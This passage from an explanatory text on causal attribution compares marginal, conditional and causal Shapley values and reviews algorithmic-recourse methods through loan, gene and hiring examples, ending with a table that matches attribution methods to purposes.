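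### Reporting more than one answer

Even with unlimited data, a perfect graph-learning algorithm usually cannot determine the direction of every arrow. It can only find the set of graphs that imply the same independences, known as a Markov equivalence class. *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (2025) notes that, for small graphs, these classes contain fewer than four graphs on average. But the largest class, in which every variable is directly linked to every other, contains n! graphs, one for each ordering of the n variables. Seven closely related measurements could therefore have 5,040 graphs that fit the data equally well.

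A causal effect can be less uncertain than the graph, because many graphs may imply the same effect. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) gives an example in which three graphs fit the data equally well, but the effect of X on W can only be zero or the product of two arrow strengths. It is more accurate to report both values than an interval between them, which would include many effects that none of the graphs implies.

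If some graphs are more plausible than others, one can give each a probability and average over them. The total uncertainty then has two parts:

variance = average variance within each graph + variance of the estimates between graphs

An analyst who picks one graph reports only the first part. Suppose both directions in the rental example are equally likely and there is enough data to make the first part negligible. The season's asymmetric credit is then either 13 or 1, with an average of 7 and a standard deviation of 6. Reporting 13 with a narrow margin of error would hide nearly all of the uncertainty. The average of 7 is also the conditional value, consistent with Rozenfeld's observation about the two directions, but it is wrong under either graph.

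When hidden common causes make an effect unidentifiable, one can often still calculate the lowest and highest values that fit the data. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) describes methods that find the narrowest possible bounds for a known graph. If the graph is unknown, one can combine the bounds from every possible graph, but this quickly becomes impractical as variables are added. The paper instead trains a network on synthetic causal models to estimate the bounds directly.

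FADO's users can at least find out which estimates to distrust. Flaxman and colleagues ran FADO on 100 random resamples of each table and measured how much each feature's estimate varied. The resulting confidence intervals were inaccurate, but features whose estimates varied more tended to have larger errors. Leaving out the features with the most variable estimates greatly reduced the average error on the rest, including on data from a light tunnel where researchers had measured the true effects.

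Analysts who draw their own causal graph can vary only the arrows they doubt. If the directions of three arrows are uncertain, there are at most eight possible graphs, so analysts can compute the attributions under each one and report the lowest and highest values for every feature.

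## Which attribution should guide a decision?

Even when the causal graph is known and the computation is exact, a prediction has several correct sets of credits, and someone has to choose which to act on. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice depends on the application. They recommend marginal Shapley values, which they call "true to the model", for understanding a particular model, and conditional values, which they call "true to the data", for using a model mainly to learn about the world. Their three supporting studies all use linear models.

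### Mortality, loans and genes

In the mortality study, which covered 25,535 Americans, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict who would die within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They left body mass index out of the model but included it when they explained the predictions. As with the unused features in the diabetes data, its marginal values were zero but its conditional values were not, and this conditional credit made the other features relatively less important. They suggest using conditional values to detect a model's indirect dependence on a sensitive feature that its developers excluded, but add that a plain analysis of correlations can also find features that stand in for the excluded one.

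We can't learn much from either kind of credit about what keeps people alive. Other things being equal, this model predicts a lower risk for people with higher blood pressure and larger waists, and the conditional credits showed much the same pattern as the marginal ones. Conditional credits take the correlations among the features from the data, but they still take the link between the features and the outcome from the model.

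The loan study used records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, and a logistic regression that predicts default. For each applicant, Chen and colleagues ranked the features by their marginal Shapley values and again by their conditional ones. For each ranking, they set up to ten of the top features to their averages, one at a time, and measured the fall in the predicted log odds of default. The log odds fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

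The marginal ranking was almost certain to win this test. A logistic regression is linear in the log odds, so setting a feature to its average changes the log odds by exactly that feature's marginal credit, and no other order can lower them faster. Chen and colleagues make essentially this point, and the test does confirm that marginal values describe the program. But they present it as a test of which explanation would help applicants get a loan, and it is the wrong test for that. It overwrites one field and leaves the others alone, while an applicant who changes one thing will often change others with it. The fields also include age, which no applicant can reset.

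In the gene study, Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. Then they fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only a few genes from any correlated group. Ranking the genes by average conditional credit recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal credit.

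For example, suppose genes A and B have a correlation of 0.9, only A affects the response, and the Lasso keeps B and drops A. Marginal values then give A no credit. If we measure credit by how much it varies between patients, and B's marginal credit is 1, the conditional credits are 0.45 for A and 0.63 for B. Conditional values therefore put A on the list, but below B. If the Lasso had kept A instead, the two conditional credits would be swapped, and B would be on the list despite having no effect.

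Conditional values thus make the ranking less dependent on which gene the Lasso kept. That is useful to a laboratory that can afford to test both genes, but it doesn't distinguish the cause from the gene correlated with it. The benchmark also defines a cause narrowly. It counts a gene that regulates one of the 40 as a mistake, even though that gene would affect the response.

Changing the model can also spread the credit. An Elastic Net is a regression that tends to share weight among correlated features, and its marginal values recovered more of the 40 genes than the Lasso's did. Chen and colleagues found that switching to an Elastic Net was about as effective as calculating conditional values, but the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, while fitting the Elastic Net took seconds. So marginal values did well even in their example of being true to the data, once the model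 spread the weight.

### When changing an input does reveal a cause

Cheng and colleagues work out when an analyst can find causes by changing a model's inputs. Their measure is the average change in the prediction when one feature switches from 0 to 1 and the others keep their values. They prove that it is nonzero for direct causes of the outcome, and only for them, under these conditions:

- The model gives the exact probability of the outcome for every combination of features.
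- There are no unmeasured variables.
- No feature is an effect of the outcome.
- The data contain no independences beyond those that the causal graph implies.

Only the third condition requires knowing which way causation runs, and meeting it is far easier than drawing a whole causal graph. For 1,000 genes, it takes 1,000 judgments about whether a gene's activity comes before the outcome, while the graph takes about 500,000 judgments about pairs of genes. Biologists can often make the first kind of judgment but not the second.

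The other conditions are harder to meet. A Lasso that drops a causal gene violates the first. If some direct causes are unmeasured, features that merely share a hidden cause with the outcome can look like causes. Cheng and colleagues consider a causal reading impossible if an unmeasured direct cause has no measured cause or effect of its own. The method also finds only direct causes, so it would miss a regulator that acts entirely through other measured genes.

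### Advice for a refused applicant

Algorithmic recourse is advice on how to reverse an unfavourable automated decision. A common approach is to find a counterfactual explanation, the smallest change to the inputs that would have produced a different decision, and recommend that change. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) uses a loan example to show how this approach goes wrong.

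A bank approves a loan if salary + 5 × savings is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 scores $200,000. Changing one input at a time, the applicant would need either $30,000 in savings or a salary of $100,000. But suppose people save 30% of their salary, so that

savings = 0.3 × salary + noise

This applicant's noise is 25,000 − 22,500 = $2,500. If the salary rises to $85,000 and the noise stays the same, savings rise to $28,000, and the score is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000. A $10,000 raise is enough because each extra dollar of salary adds one point directly and 1.5 points through savings.

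Shapley values for the same applicant give different guidance. In the simulated population, the average salary is $100,000 and average savings are $30,000, so the average score is $250,000. The applicant scores $50,000 below that average, and Shapley values divide this shortfall as follows.

| | Salary | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −25,000 | −25,000 |
| Symmetric causal | −43,750 | −6,250 |
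| Asymmetric causal | −62,500 | +12,500 |

The causal rows correctly show that the low salary also reduces the savings, and the last row shows that the applicant saves more than expected at that salary. But no row contains the $10,000, because Shapley values measure the distance from an average applicant, and this person only has to reach the bank's threshold. Shapley values also don't account for how hard each change is.

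The advice depends as much on how difficult each change is as on the causal graph. A dollar of savings adds five points and a dollar of salary only 2.5, so the raise is the better advice only if money is easier to earn than to save. Karimi and colleagues measure difficulty by dividing each change by the feature's range in the data, which makes the savings route about twice as difficult. This measure might not fit every applicant, since some have relatives who would give them the money.

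Downstream effects can also make recourse harder. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a lender that requires income to exceed spending by 1 unit. An applicant has an income of 1 and spends 0.5. If their spending stayed the same, they would need 0.5 units of extra income. If they spent half of any extra income, they would need 1 unit, and if they spent all of it, no raise would be enough.

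Karimi and colleagues also tried their method on German credit records. For 50 people whom a model had classed as risky, advice that ignored causal effects required on average 39% more effort than causal advice when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. One 32-year-old man would have had to wait six years under the non-causal advice. The causal advice was to apply the next year for a loan $800 smaller, which would also shorten the repayment period.

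The method could not have done worse than the non-causal advice, because it searches for the action that takes the least effort under a given causal model, and both were compared under that same model. The percentages show how much effort the method saves if the model is right. Here the graph was an assumption and the equations came from linear regression. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, a 2020 paper, warns that a wrong causal model can lead to recommendations that take more effort than necessary or don't work at all.

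### Changing the decision without changing the outcome

Suppose the applicant borrows $5,000 from a relative the day before applying. Savings rise to $30,000 and the bank approves the loan, but the applicant is no more likely to repay it. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance, such as this loan approval, from improvement, which is a change in the real outcome that the model predicts. In the paper's example, a hospital admits visitors who a model predicts are unlikely to have Covid. An infected visitor can get admitted by using cough drops to hide a symptom.

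The causal recourse of Karimi and colleagues doesn't prevent this, because its causal model includes the features and the prediction but not the real outcome. König and colleagues add the outcome to the model and look for the easiest action that makes a good outcome sufficiently probable. Such an action always changes a cause of the outcome, so the method never recommends hiding a symptom or altering a suppressor feature such as the lorry's empty weight.

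They compared the approaches on four simulated datasets. In one, an employer's model uses programmers' experience, degree and GitHub activity to predict whether they have senior-level skills. The table shows what happened to rejected applicants who followed the advice, with a target probability of 95% for the two causal methods.

| Advice | Skilled afterwards | Accepted | Accepted by a refitted model | Average cost |
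|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
| Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.11 |
| Improvement-focused recourse | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |

The advice from the first two methods was to polish a GitHub profile, for example by uploading more code changes. The third method's advice was to get a degree or more experience, which the researchers rated as about 100 times as demanding as the advice from causal recourse. An applicant who only wants the job might reasonably prefer the easier advice. König and colleagues argue that following it is risky because employers refit their models. The fourth column supports them in the hiring example, but in the Covid simulation refitted models still accepted at least 99% of the people who followed the corresponding advice to hide their symptoms.

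Advice that truly improves the outcome also comes with a guarantee. If an action leads to a good outcome with probability γ, and the model accepts people whose predicted probability of a good outcome exceeds t, then

probability of acceptance ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, at least 90% of those who act will be accepted. This holds only if the model's predictions stay accurate on average after people act. König and colleagues prove that the best possible predictor on the original data has this property for groups of similar people if they act only on causes of the outcome, there are no hidden common causes, and the data already include people like those who have acted. Their experiments also assume a correct causal model.

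This work casts doubt on Chen and colleagues' main example of when an explanation should be true to the model, which is a refused applicant who wants to know what to change. König and colleagues argue that such an explanation mainly serves someone who wants to contest a decision. For example, a person rejected by a screening model because of their country of origin needs to know that the model used it, even though they can't change it. Someone who wants to know what to change, like the refused applicant, is seeking recourse and needs advice that is true to the process behind the outcome. In practice the advice has to respect the model too, because becoming creditworthy doesn't help the applicant if the bank's formula can't detect the change.

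### How certain can advice to one person be?

Advice for an individual depends on that person's noise, which even experiments may not reveal. Plečko and colleagues consider a yes-or-no action X and a score W, where the decision is favourable if W is at least 1. In one world, W = X + U, with standard normal noise U. In the other, the noise changes sign for people who act, so their score is W = 1 − U. Both worlds produce the same records and experimental results because U and −U have the same distribution. Yet a person who has not acted and scores 0.5 would reach 1.5 by acting in the first world and stay at 0.5 in the second.

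One option is to give people the average result for others like them. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) notes that this requires only the causal graph, not the full structural causal model needed for individual advice, but is less accurate for any one person.

Plečko and colleagues also question the assumption that a person's noise stays the same between the first application and the second. They imagine a student who skips office hours and scores 0 on an exam with a pass mark of 1. Attending adds 1 point, so if everything else stayed the same, the student would score exactly 1 and pass. But the score also depends on ability, which lasts, and on stress and sleep, which will be different next time. Once stress and sleep vary, the student's chance of passing is only 50%.

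To learn how much of the noise persists, an analyst needs records of the same people before and after they act. Plečko and colleagues had records of 10,459 applicants for home-equity credit, but had to simulate what happened after the applicants acted. With simulated before-and-after records for everyone the model had refused, their most flexible method predicted the results for 50 test applicants better than a method that ignored people's earlier values.

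The evidence has changed little since then. *RecourseBench* (2026) tests recourse methods under the same conditions on four standard datasets, and notes that the right criteria depend on the context. None of the experiments described here involved real applicants following the advice and applying again.

### Matching the attribution to the purpose

Whatever attribution an analyst chooses, readers need to know how it was defined. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting this, which they say is not an agreed standard. Three items define the question: the model and output to explain, what counts as a feature, and the reference for comparison. Four define the method: the value function, the sampling scheme, the axioms the method satisfies, and the approximation error. The last three cover evidence: a check that the credits change when the model or its training labels are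 randomized, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and the known weaknesses that apply.

Sarpong and Commey give the example of a credit-risk model with 14 features. The report on it fits in a paragraph and includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. For tabular data like these, they recommend using marginal values by default, and discussing conditional values when the correlation is structural, such as when one column is calculated from another.

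The checklist includes neither a causal graph nor the decision that will rest on the credits. A report on the $75,000 applicant could therefore meet all ten items and still lead readers to think the salary has to reach $100,000. An analyst who expects readers to act on the report should add the graph and state which arrows are in doubt and which changes are possible.

The table matches five common purposes to methods. A discrimination audit has more than one row because a program can ignore a protected field and still treat groups differently. The last of those rows lists the test from the admissions example, where gender was added after department.

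| Purpose | Suitable method | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging a model | Marginal values | The model and a sample of typical inputs |
| Recourse | A search for the cheapest action that improves the outcome and changes the decision, instead of Shapley values | The decision rule, the causal graph including the outcome, and the cost of each action; for individual advice, also the equations or before-and-after records |
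| Discrimination audit: does the program use the protected field? | Marginal values | The model and a sample of typical inputs |
| Discrimination audit: do other fields stand in for it? | Conditional values | The joint distribution of the features, including the protected one |
| Discrimination audit: does an unacceptable route remain? | Asymmetric values, with the acceptable routes first | Which routes are acceptable, and which other legitimate features must also come first |
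| Scientific discovery: which variables are worth testing? | Conditional values, or marginal values of a model that spreads weight | The joint distribution of the features; later experiments to separate causes from companions |
| Scientific discovery: what affects the outcome? | Do-Shapley values, or separate causal effects | A causal graph in which the effects are identifiable, or experiments |
| Fault diagnosis | Conditional outlier scores, or contributions of noise terms; simple ranking by z-score for a single strong fault | Records from normal operation; for the causal methods, usually also the graph, and for noise terms the equations |
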